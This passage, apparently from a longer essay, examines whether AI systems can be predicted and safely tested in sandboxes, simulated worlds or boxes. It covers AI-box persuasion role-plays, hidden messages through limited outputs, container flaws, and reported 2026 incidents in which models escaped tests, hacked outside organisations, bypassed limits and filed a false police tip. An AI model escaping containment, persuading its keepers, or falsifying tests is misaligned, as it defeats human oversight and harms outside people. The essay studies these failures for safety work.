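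Yudkowsky uses the term Vingean uncertainty for what happens when people come to think an agent more capable and so become less sure of its actions but more sure of the outcome. He shows that they do not derive their forecast of the outcome from forecasts of the moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer gives each a 5% chance. RandomBlue is an imaginary player that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities the observer would assign to Deep Blue. The observer therefore gives both players the same move probabilities on every turn, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move by Deep Blue suggests that it found something good, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

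The observer can predict that Deep Blue will win because they know what it is for. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but can predict that they will arrive, because the friend wants to get there and knows the way. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that the smarter AI systems are, the easier it is to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward".

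Nobody knows what outcome an AI system with unknown aims will pursue. If a programmer rewrote Stockfish to lose as quickly as it could, the new engine would be as skilful as the old one and its moves as hard to guess, but titotal should then expect to win. Another engine might play to win unless the prize was over a million dollars, and then play to lose. Its rating, based on ordinary games, would still be high but would give the wrong forecast for the matches with the highest stakes.

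Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this objection to inferring safety from a system's goals. They argue that if a goal is only a summary of what the system tends to do, then using it to predict the system's behaviour assumes the prediction in advance. If the system learned its goal in training, the designers may be wrong about what it learned. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze might have learned to prefer red floors, and might start painting the ground once it has red paint. Engineers could avoid this by writing the goal directly into the system, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard that as a fantasy for the kinds of system that now look likely to lead to general AI.

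Their charge of circularity seems too strong. Kasparov's record summarises what he tended to do, and it is good evidence about his next game. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* makes a similar point with a thermostat. If a room stays at 20°C while the heating goes on and off unpredictably, an observer can infer that something is controlling the temperature without looking inside the thermostat. But a record is a good guide only if the next case resembles the earlier ones in the ways that affect behaviour, and with the prize-sensitive engine it does not.

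People can also infer some things about an agent whose aims they do not know. Yudkowsky suggests that if people found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that it moved electrical power efficiently for some purpose. Yampolskiy expects all sufficiently intelligent agents to share instrumental goals, meaning goals that help with almost any final aim. He quotes Nick Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Most of what people can predict about a powerful agent with unknown aims is a reason not to release it.

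### A faithful model or a simple one

A model that matched a superintelligence in every choice would itself be a superintelligence, just as a model that matched Deep Blue's every move would play chess as well as Deep Blue. It would also carry the same dangers as the original. A simplified model is easier to study and probably safer to run, but it may leave out a crucial feature.

Yampolskiy describes a similar dilemma about explanations. Suppose a neural network uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. An explanation that gives every fact and every weight is accurate but just copies the network. An explanation that cites the two most important facts is readable, but the network might have produced a different decision from those two alone. He supports this with a theorem about data compression. There are 2^N strings of N bits and only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten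 every string without losing information. But the theorem does not show that a particular system's decisions are among the incompressible cases, and scientists often find short descriptions of things that look complicated.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a controller for an AI system would have to be a faithful model of it, with the same structure, and might itself need predicting just as much. They rely on the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), often summarised as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They read too much into the theorem. A thermostat regulates a room well with two responses, on and off, without being anything like a copy of the room, because it only has to register the differences that call for a different response.

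A worse problem is that a simple model can score well on ordinary measures of accuracy despite what it omits. Suppose a system behaves well except in one decision in a million, when it sees a chance to seize control. A model that always forecasts good behaviour is right 99.9999% of the time. If the system makes a million decisions a day, the model will miss an attempt about once a day. The formula for the file-deleting program had the same fault on a small scale, since it described typical runs but was badly wrong about 27.

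A model can leave out almost everything about a system and still predict one thing exactly, such as that a chess program will make a legal move. But the modeller has to know which details are safe to leave out. For the chess program this is easy, because somebody wrote the code that lists the legal moves. A large trained network has no such code, and one aim of interpretability research is to find an equivalent inside it. This is the strongest support for step 4 of the argument from comprehension, which says that a model requires understanding. People can build a rough model of a system with very little understanding of it, but they need some understanding to know where they can trust the model.

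### How much prediction safety requires

Safety does not require fully predicting what an AI system will do. Yudkowsky points out that a novice who cannot imagine every move a chess program might make still knows that the program will not reach out and knock over the board. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control as fully predicting an AI system's actions and making it meet safety requirements in every possible scenario, and argues that nobody can achieve it. Haider therefore recommends less than complete control, using approximate methods and accepting a small rate of error.

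Rough forecasts often succeed where detailed ones fail. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* notes that people can reliably predict the statistics of the motion in fairly simple chaotic systems, even when they cannot predict particular events. Yampolskiy himself cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes that nobody can predict in detail without running them step by step. They found that some of these become predictable when described more coarsely.

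A rough forecast of safety is harder to make, because safety means that certain things never happen. The keepers have to rule out every route to harm, including those nobody has thought of, just as the eleventh-century householder would not have thought of the air conditioner. The novice can be confident about the board only because the program's output is a chess move. Yudkowsky warns that even a tic-tac-toe program might have wider options if it could use its computer's transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. A hostile AI system also tries to make its forecasters wrong, which a chaotic system does not do.

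In a Nautilus article with the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt, Yampolskiy argues that merely probabilistic confidence is unacceptable when the stakes are so high. The same article says that people have only probabilistic confidence in mathematical proofs and software, so this standard would rule out practically everything. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the more reasonable demand that a forecast's error provably stay within a set margin, but they know of no reliable way to produce such a forecast for systems likely to be generally intelligent.

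Chess helps show why such a margin is hard to establish. The rating formula gives titotal one chance in 24,000 of beating Carlsen, but titotal remarks that the real odds would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk. When a calculated risk is that small, most of the actual risk may come from things the model leaves out.

### Letting a machine build the model

Vinge's principle applies to people without machine aid, so the keepers could use a machine to make the forecasts. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a predictor that is more complex than the AI system but not itself intelligent, and they call the idea purely speculative. Chess has something like it in endgame tablebases, which record the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. A weak player can use one to tell whether an engine's move gives up a winning position, and the table has no aims of its own.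 But programmers could build these tables only because a computer can work through all such positions, which nobody can do for the full game, let alone for the real world.

A predictor for a superintelligence would therefore probably have to be intelligent too, and someone would have to establish that it could be trusted. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same problem for an agent that uses intelligent subsystems to help it reason, and concludes that the agent must keep them weak, contained or aligned with its own goals. Keeping the predictor weak makes it easier to trust, but it may then miss what a stronger system is planning. If it is strong and has bad aims, it could give a false forecast, and its users might have no way to tell.

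The keepers might use a trusted machine to check a slightly more capable one, then use that machine to check the next, and so on. If each of ten checks has a 99% chance of being sound, and their failures are independent, there is about a 90% chance that all ten are sound. The failures might well not be independent, because machines trained in similar ways can share the same flaws.

Haider also raises a logical obstacle, using the example of an AI system called Deep Thought 1.0, which acts only when it can prove that the consequences are good and must design a more powerful successor. One shortcut would be to prove that everything the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out if both AIs reason within the same formal system, because a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that all its own theorems are true. This does not establish Haider's conclusion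 that no containment mechanism can be foolproof, because Deep Thought 1.0 might still prove something narrower, such as that its successor has no means of sending a message. Since it could not predict everything the successor will do, it would have to base this proof on general facts about how the successor works.

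## The view that a system can be run in a simulated world without being understood

The main reply to the argument from comprehension is that an AI system's keepers don't have to model it, because they can run an exact copy of it in a simulated world, as the owner of the file-deleting program did. If so, step 3 (a simulation requires a model) is false for this kind of simulation, even if step 4 (a model requires understanding) is true.

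### Copying a mind without a theory of it

Brains are a harder case than software because nobody has a copy of a brain's program. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue in *Whole Brain Emulation* that people could still copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, by scanning a particular brain in fine detail and building software that behaves in essentially the same way.

They distinguish emulation from simulation. Suppose a system is in state x(t) at time t. A rule f and the current input I determine its next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is g(x(t)). A second system *simulates* the first if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts in nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It *emulates* the first if it also moves from state to state by the same rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A predictive model is at best a simulation. An exact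 copy of an AI system is an emulation, and an unusually good one because its rule and starting state are identical to the original's.

A computer can copy a program's digital state without error, but an emulated brain could not match its original so closely. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in the starting state can grow until the emulation and the brain do different things. They would accept errors smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original might have done.

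To emulate a brain, people would need a database of its parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish this knowledge of how brain tissue is organised from knowledge of why it is organised that way. For example, the brain may combine separate features into one concept through synchronised rhythms. If those rhythms arise from how neurons work, a correct emulation of the neurons will produce them, even if the person running it has never heard of the theory. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the method as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

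Computing power can partly substitute for understanding. The 2008 roadmap lists eleven levels at which people might model a brain, from broad mental functions down to quantum interactions. A modeller working near the top has to understand what whole brain areas do, which is probably very complicated. Lower down, the modeller can rely on better-understood physics but needs far more computation, perhaps an impossible amount at the quantum level. Most experts at a 2007 workshop guessed that emulation would require an intermediate level, which models individual neurons and their electrical or chemical states. The argument from comprehension is most plausible at the top of this range, but an exact copy of a program belongs near the bottom.

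Emulating a brain would take some understanding, and Sandberg and Bostrom do not claim otherwise. Somebody would have to know which details affect behaviour and which the scan can leave out. Engineers already know this for software. The electric currents in a chip affect a program only through the bits they represent, so a copy of the bits keeps everything that matters to the program.

In *The Singularity*, a reply to critics of an earlier paper, Chalmers used brain emulation against an argument much like Nield's. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander had argued that people could design a system more intelligent than themselves only if they had complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers answered that people could first emulate a brain by brute force, then develop the theory by experimenting on the emulation. He added that machine learning might reach intelligence by a very different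 route. Human brain emulation remains hypothetical, but machine learning has since produced highly capable systems that their makers cannot fully explain.

### Running a system in order to understand it

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, thought that simulation can help even when people know little about the laws that govern a system's inner workings, because they usually care about only a few of its properties (*The Sciences of the Artificial*, 1996). Scientists knew a great deal about how matter behaves before they knew about molecules, and engineers can build safe bridges without a settled theory of elementary particles.

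This part of Simon's discussion is about simplified models, not exact copies, so it bears on step 4 but not step 3. The modeller can ignore most of the internal structure but must know, or guess, the part that is "crucial to the abstraction". In a bridge, that part might be the strength of the steel, but nobody yet knows what it is in a large trained network.

A few pages later Simon gives an example that suits exact copies better. Time-sharing systems let many people use one computer at once. Their designers had only fragments of theory to guide them, most of the first designs had serious faults, and most forecasts of performance were badly wrong. Engineers made progress by building the systems, watching them and changing them. In Simon's view, people had to build and observe these systems to understand them, whereas steps 3 and 4 assume that understanding comes first.

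But a bad time-sharing system only kept its users waiting, so its designers could safely learn from real users. Anyone testing a dangerous AI system would have to simulate the users too. Simon accepts the common complaint that a simulation is no better than the assumptions built into it. Running an exact copy of the AI system requires no assumptions about how it works, so the doubtful assumptions are all about the simulated world around it.

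### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

In 2010 Chalmers considered what people should do if AI systems began to design ever better AI systems until they reached superintelligence, a process often called the singularity. He suggested creating the first such systems in virtual worlds, where they could act freely without directly affecting the real world. People could then study their behaviour and internal processing in many environments before giving any of them access to the real world.

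Chalmers's ideal, which he calls the leakproof singularity, is a virtual world that nothing can leave. Its designers would choose its laws so that no action inside could open a way out. He contrasts this with the film *The Matrix*, in which people can leave a simulated world by taking a red pill.

He then argues that a perfectly leakproof world would be pointless, because anyone who observes it receives information from it. That information can affect what the observers do, and they are able to release the system, since the purpose of the test is to release systems that pass. A system that knew about them might offer to cure diseases or end poverty, and point out how many people would die while they hesitated. A superintelligence could study human psychology to work out which message would persuade them. If it had read enough human writing to model its observers, it might not need to send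 a message, because it could behave in whatever way would lead them to release it.

The keepers therefore have to stop information from getting in as well as out. They must not talk to the systems or give them texts about people. Some information will get in anyway, because people designed the world and a clever inhabitant could learn about them from the world's oddities. Chalmers concludes that confining a superintelligence to a virtual world is "almost certainly impossible", because if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will. The danger comes from how well the system understands its keepers, and the argument would be the same even if the keepers understood the system perfectly.

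Chalmers still recommends virtual worlds for the weaker systems that would come first. Their keepers could probably watch them for a while without losing control, which is safer than giving them physical bodies. The computer that runs the world also limits how far its inhabitants can improve themselves. Designers could limit them further by giving the world a simple physics and running the inhabitants' minds as separate programs. An inhabitant that examined its body would then find no brain in it, and would have trouble modifying its mind. If the systems seemed safe, the keepers could allow limited communication first, and later physical access and access to their own code.

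Yampolskiy went further, arguing that people should never release such a system, even if they have reason to think it is benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed. He replied that somebody will probably build an unconfined system eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. He also said that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that people observe. The people running a simulation could therefore reduce the danger by observing less of it, for example by collecting only a score at the end, but they would then learn less about the system.

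### Cannell's sandbox worlds

The engineer Jacob Cannell developed a more detailed plan in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). A simbox is a simulation sandbox, and LOVE stands for learning others' values or empowerment. Cannell would raise AI agents from the beginning in low-technology worlds and see how they treat one another. The agents would have no concept of a computer or a simulation, so they would be unlikely to guess that they lived in a simulation. He thinks their limited knowledge would also make them easy to contain, because what an agent can do depends heavily on what it has learned. For example, a genius raised in a village around 400 BCE might at best become a philosopher like Plato, but would more likely become a farmer.

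The simplest world would be a text adventure in which agents type commands and a language model describes the results. Later worlds might resemble the building game Minecraft, and the most elaborate would look real. Magic would replace technology, and the agents would have to work out how it functions, which would test their ability to invent. Some spells could stand in for specific technologies, such as doomsday weapons.

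Cannell defines alignment as the degree to which an agent changes the world as other agents would want. To measure it, designers would create situations in which one agent's choices strongly affect the others, and panels of people would score what the agent does. Narrow AI systems would learn to predict those scores so that the method could cover more cases. Cannell would never give the agents the scores, because an agent that learns from its judges' approval may learn to deceive them.

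In the most demanding test, one agent gains supreme power over its world. It can then either keep that power and leave all the other agents dead, or give up its own life to bring them back and empower them permanently. Cannell also suggests running several worlds in parallel, taking the losers out at the end, and letting them choose which winner's world to live in.

Religion could make these tests less informative. An agent that expects a god to reward good behaviour after death has a selfish reason to behave well, so its kindness is poor evidence of altruism. Cannell observes that human societies have repeatedly come to believe in divine judgement, and in a sandbox that belief would be roughly correct. He would design cultures without this belief, and finds some encouragement in Confucianism and Greek philosophy. If that failed, he would give the agents a religion whose rules have little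 to do with altruism.

Cannell would not test a system that has absorbed much of the internet. Such a system might be hard to contain, but he worries more that it could realise it was in a simulation, which would spoil the test. Current language models do not meet his condition, because their developers train them on enormous amounts of online text, including text about computers, simulated worlds and AI testing. To use his method, developers would have to train different systems without much of the material that made the current ones capable.

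Cannell intends the method for agents of about human level, or slightly beyond it in some respects, not for a superintelligence. He accepts that a superintelligence might infer the rough shape of the outside world from a single short lifetime, but he thinks it would need about as much computation as a whole civilisation, and that somebody would notice.

### Whether a simulated world can be rich enough

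The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen objected to Chalmers that intelligence is more than information processing and depends on having a body in an environment. Chalmers replied that designers can give the system a robot body, or simulate its physical and cultural surroundings along with its mind. He granted that this might take more resources than simulating a brain alone. In a rough estimate of the time needed to emulate human intelligence, he allowed until the end of this century for cells and their connections, another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and one more for the body and its interactions with the environment.

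Language models weaken Heylighen's objection, since they have become highly capable without bodies. But they learned from the writing of people who have bodies and live in the real world. Human text is an easy substitute for a rich environment, but Chalmers and Cannell want to keep it out of the simulated world.

Cannell thinks sandbox testing would still require little extra computing. If developers need N training runs to perfect a design anyway, they can do all N in sandboxes and then train the final system outside, for a total of N + 1. The simulated worlds would need little computing because, like video games, they would compute in detail only what an agent is observing. Most of the computing would go to running the agents. Cannell estimated in 2022 that 1,000 graphics processors could run between 100 and 1,000 agents at normal human speed if the agents shared most of their memories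 and skills.

The N + 1 figure depends on agents learning about as well from an invented world as from the real one. That seems doubtful for systems that learn mainly from text. The internet already supplies text about the real world, but the inhabitants of a sandbox would have to develop their own culture or receive one that people had written and checked for hints about computers.

Peter McCluskey, who assessed the plan in *Blog post review* (2022), finds sandbox testing promising but expects it to fail because of computing costs, which will either make it too expensive to compete with other methods or lead developers to release systems after too little testing. He thinks a small village would reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but that testers would need a larger society to learn how an agent treats outsiders. An agent that sees few resources in the simulation may be less ambitious than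 it would be in the real world, while one that sees whole planets to exploit may try to turn them into computers. The simulation could not support those computers, and the failure might reveal that the world is artificial. McCluskey guesses that the simulation would shut down at that point.

### Agents raised inside and outside the sandbox

Cannell's plan has a gap that the simple argument from exact copies does not have. Cannell wants to test designs more than individual agents. Once a design has passed, developers would use it to train a new agent with access to real human knowledge. The new agent would have the same learning program as the agents in the sandbox but different stored numbers, so it would not be a copy of any tested agent. It might be dangerous even if every agent raised in the sandbox was kind.

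Cannell hopes to run many tests of varying complexity and find regularities that predict how a design will behave when developers scale it up and release it. Those regularities would be a predictive model, and developers would still have to know whether it held in a world so different from the sandbox.

Steven Byrnes gives a reason to worry about this in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), although he is writing about human instincts, not sandboxes. Cannell explains much of human motivation by a drive for empowerment, which roughly means having many options in the future. Byrnes thinks people instead have a set of cruder drives that together approximate such a goal, and he warns that approximations tend to fail in new environments. For example, there is some evidence that the brain's inborn face detector responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, a pattern that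 in ordinary life is usually a face. An agent raised among cartoon creatures might similarly attach its concern for others to a feature that only cartoon creatures have, in which case it would pass every test in the sandbox but not care about people.

McCluskey considers a different failure, in which something about the sandbox prevents an agent from rapidly improving itself, but the same design does improve itself rapidly once outside. He puts the chance of this below 1%, but thinks it deserves more thought before anyone relies on the method.

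Developers could avoid the gap by releasing the tested agent unchanged, but an agent trained without any information about computers would be of little use until it had learned about the real world, and that learning would change its stored numbers. The makers of a language model can test and release exactly the same numbers, but their system already contains information about tests. It is therefore hard to find a system that is ignorant enough for Cannell's kind of test and also identical to the one people will use.

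### The moral standing of simulated minds

Some people object that such tests would be wrong even if they worked. After Chalmers presented his idea at a conference in 2009, a reader named Martin Budden commented on the blog post *The Leakproof Singularity* (2009) that the idea of caging intelligence was repugnant, "No matter how gilded the cage."

The possibility of suffering is a stronger objection to exact copies than to predictive models. If an AI system can suffer, an exact copy of it presumably can too, while a curve fitted to the system's past behaviour presumably cannot. Some philosophers think that only biological systems can be conscious, and if they are right, no program can suffer. Chalmers thinks it more likely that a system made of any material can be conscious if it is organised in the right way. He therefore says that switching off a simulated world with conscious inhabitants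 would be a form of genocide, and suggests slowing the simulation down instead.

The problem is severe for Cannell's worlds, because testing whether the winner revives the losers requires some agents to die. The agents would also live in harsh conditions and never learn the truth about their world. Cannell suggests avoiding or faking pain where possible and archiving all agents of moral worth so that people can revive them later. He estimates that a human-sized mind would take up roughly ten terabytes, which cost about $100 a year to store, and expects that running one might one day take only about $10 of electricity a year. He does not think these obligations should yet weigh as heavily as the risk of human extinction.

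Archiving might make up for an early death, but it would not answer Budden's objection to confinement itself. If simulated minds matter morally, their keepers have a reason to run fewer and gentler tests, even though they would learn most from many harsh ones. These moral concerns do not support the argument from comprehension, because a test can be informative even if it is wrong to run.

### What the keepers still have to know

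People still need other kinds of knowledge to learn anything from running a copy. Similarly, Sandberg and Bostrom say that people would need some understanding of higher-level phenomena to test a brain emulation.

The keepers have to decide which situations to stage. Simon notes that a bridge in normal use is simply a level surface for vehicles, and that people learn about its materials only when it is overloaded. Similarly, a power-seeking system might behave just like a harmless one until it has a good opportunity to gain power. The keepers have to think of that opportunity and build it into the simulated world. They can draw on long experience of what tempts people if the agents are human-like, but the opportunity that tempts a superintelligence might depend on facts that nobody knows, as the air conditioner does in Yudkowsky's example.

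Testers also have to recognise harm. The owner of the file-deleting program could see that the files were gone. But if a copy of a superintelligence designs a new drug in a simulated laboratory, the simulated patients will respond only as their programmers thought they would. Even when the consequences are visible, they may be hard to judge. McCluskey expects a well-designed sandbox to give clear evidence of whether an agent will help others or try to conquer the world. Yet a kind agent might conquer the world to stop a cruel one from doing so, and Cannell's hardest test measures what the agent does with its power afterwards.

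Good behaviour can also have more than one explanation. An agent might spare the others because it cares about them, because it fears a god, or because it has guessed that somebody is testing it. McCluskey adds that an agent trained to be altruistic in the way people are may also come to want to look altruistic. The keepers can try to separate these motives by changing the situation, for example by removing the god from the agent's culture, but they can only do this for motives they have thought of. They could also read the agent's thoughts, which Cannell expects his judges to be able to do. But he warns that examining every important decision this way may take too many resources, and McCluskey doubts that the thoughts would translate readily into English.

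## Whether a closed test environment stays closed

Alfonseca and colleagues assumed perfect containment, but in practice people have to build the closed environment. A test in a simulated world is safe only if nothing harmful gets out while it runs, and containment can fail in four main ways. The equipment may have a technical flaw. The system may persuade its operators to let it out. The outputs that the operators allow may be harmful. Or the operators may release the system deliberately, because it is profitable or convenient.

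### Technical flaws

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy searched a public database for security flaws in the products people commonly use to isolate a program from the rest of a computer. They report in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that in the previous two years critical flaws had turned up in every major product they checked, and that new flaws were appearing fast enough to suggest many more. They thought people could probably find and fix the easier flaws, but saw no reason to expect any of these products to contain a system smarter than a person.

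Even on a machine disconnected from the internet, the system might falsify the test results, disable the monitoring, or alter the hardware so that part of the system survives the test. A container therefore has to protect the test as well as the outside world. Babcock and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of barrier so that a single bug does not open them all. They would add tripwires, which shut the system down if it does something suspicious, and internal walls that keep it from disabling the tripwires or learning what they are.

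In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The models then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. These models were not superintelligent, and *Guidelines* had warned of this kind of failure nine years earlier.

The disclosure led a rival company, Anthropic, to search 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests, in which its Claude models try to break into simulated networks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in total. At one of them, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither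 had noticed anything.

These models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the test environment had left the connection open, so the models had not broken out of anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident that the first search missed, which happened in January and came to light in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

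In July Anthropic considered the three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had found two recurring problems in the models. They tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Both accounts seem right. Anyone could have found the fault by testing the connection, without knowing anything about Claude, but the damage depended on what the models did once they reached the internet.

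Anthropic has since added a program that monitors for a model trying to escape or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company also reviewed other recent tests and found more misconfigured containers. Models had used the misconfigurations but had not compromised any outside system.

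### Persuading the keepers

Suppose engineers successfully confine a system so that it has no internet connection or machinery and can only answer questions in text. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), calls such a system an Oracle AI. Its easiest way to escape is probably to influence the person who reads its answers.

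In 2002, Yudkowsky began testing whether an AI could persuade a person to let it out of a closed environment. In a series of role-plays conducted by text, he played the AI and someone else played a gatekeeper who could give it full access to the outside world. *Risks and mitigation strategies* reports that a gatekeeper who refused to the end received $10, and that Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper in three of his five attempts, using only argument.

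The five conversations are weak evidence about how often persuasion would succeed. Even if they were a random sample, three successes in five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky has kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether it would work on a trained team. The gatekeepers also risked very little, while a real one would have far more to lose and might need a colleague's agreement before opening anything.

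On the other hand, a superintelligence should be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky. *Risks and mitigation strategies* compares an Oracle AI to a committee of extremely smart and convincing people who work together perfectly at high speed. An unselfish keeper would not solve the problem, because the system could make the humanitarian offers that Chalmers described.

The role-plays refute the claim that nobody could be talked into opening the box, since one success is enough. They also suggest that understanding an opponent gives limited protection. Most of the gatekeepers let Yudkowsky out even though they knew that he was human, what he wanted and how he would try to get it.

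### Harm through permitted outputs

Keepers can rely less on willpower if they restrict what the system can send them. Yampolskiy took this approach in his work on AI confinement. According to *Guidelines*, he classified ways of communicating with an AI by how much information they share, looked for questions that would be safe to ask, and proposed a protocol that prevents the AI from hiding messages inside innocent-looking ones.

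*Thinking Inside the Box* considers a similar restriction, and *Risks and mitigation strategies* gives an example in which the system can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so a hundred answers carry up to about 158 bits, enough for roughly 20 characters of ordinary text. If the system may instead give a probability to three digits, each answer can carry about 10 bits, and 16 answers can hold as much as 100 of the restricted ones. However, the keepers may need fewer follow-up questions, which offsets some of the extra risk.

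Limiting the number of bits in an answer restricts hidden messages, but it does not restrict what people do with the answer. If the keepers ask whether a new drug is safe, a false "yes" could kill people. *Risks and mitigation strategies* warns that an Oracle AI could steer human development in a direction it chooses through its answers alone. If the AI is also allowed to design technology, a design could include a harmful feature that nobody can detect.

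One safeguard is to ask only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and then check a random selection of the answers. The keepers must make the selection after the system has answered, so that it cannot be honest only on the answers that will be checked. If a thousand randomly chosen answers all turn out to be right, the keepers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the answers are wrong. That is good enough for many purposes, but a system that lies once in 100,000 answers would very probably pass. The method also rules out questions that people could never answer, which are the ones they would most want a superintelligence to answer.

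Another safeguard is to put the same question to several systems that cannot communicate. A lie works only if they all tell it, which is unlikely if they are very different and do not know each other's aims. To rely on this, the keepers would have to understand the systems well enough to know that they are different.

Today's AI agents have far wider channels to the outside world than an Oracle AI. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some cases involved US federal, state or local agency websites, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Anthropic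 described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a web form. Its job was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The police responded that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

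Claude did not have to escape to do any of this, because it already had access to the web. Nobody needed a theory of how Claude works to see the danger, because a system that carries out made-up tasks on random websites will sooner or later submit a form that somebody takes seriously.

### Deliberate release

Even if a test environment has no flaws and nobody can manipulate its keepers, its owners can still open it. Chalmers noted that the purpose of the test is to release systems that pass, so some releases are planned. Containment fails if the owners release a system on too little evidence, which McCluskey feared developers would do if testing cost too much.

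Pressure to keep a system running could grow while it is still in its box. *Risks and mitigation strategies* points out that an Oracle AI might become so important to the economy that people would not dare to turn it off, whatever it did. This could happen without any deception, if its answers were useful enough for people to depend on them.

Developers already face a milder version of this conflict. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some training or slowed some releases, but that neither was stopping. This shows that an escape during testing is not by itself enough to end development, although it does not show that either company would knowingly release a system it thought catastrophic.

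Researchers can open a closed test environment for convenience, without any decision by the company. *Guidelines* warns that if a container is incompatible with researchers' tools, or maddening to configure, someone may break a vital part of its security to get around a limitation. The strictest design may therefore be less safe in practice than a looser one that researchers don't try to bypass.

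### Security and usefulness

As with Chalmers's virtual worlds, keepers who observe less of a system are safer but learn less about it. *Guidelines* distinguishes light, medium and heavy containment for this reason. Under heavy containment, the system cannot send any message complex enough to manipulate a person. That might be acceptable for a system that proves theorems, but a channel limited to yes-or-no answers would reveal little about how an agent would run a company's accounts.

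The trade-off is especially sharp in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic runs these tests without its released models' safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in the July incidents. So the tests that reveal the most about a model's abilities also depend most on the container.

Internet access raises the same problem. It makes a test more realistic, and the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed it in a test where Claude went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Institute no longer allows it by default. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has gone further and cut live web access for all its internal evaluations. This closes the route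 by which Claude reached the police, but the company now has to use imitations of the web to learn how its models behave on it.

Such losses can still be worth accepting. *Risks and mitigation strategies* argues that even an imperfect box removes many physical means of escape. It adds that a safe Oracle AI should be easier to specify than a safe autonomous one. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would want an autonomous AI to act on different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. The keepers can therefore put off some very hard questions about values, but only while the system stays confined.

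### The European Commission's response

European regulators are now considering whether a leak from a test environment breaks the law. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents. The office sent them after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. A company could answer questions on all three without being able to explain how its models think.

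As of December 6, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. It could do so in December or wait until January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. If it finds a breach of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

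*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Act exempts research and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A research exemption is easy to justify when a system under test cannot affect anyone outside the laboratory. In the cases the Commission is examining, the two companies' models broke into four other organisations' computers, which makes an exemption much harder to justify.

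### What the keepers have to understand

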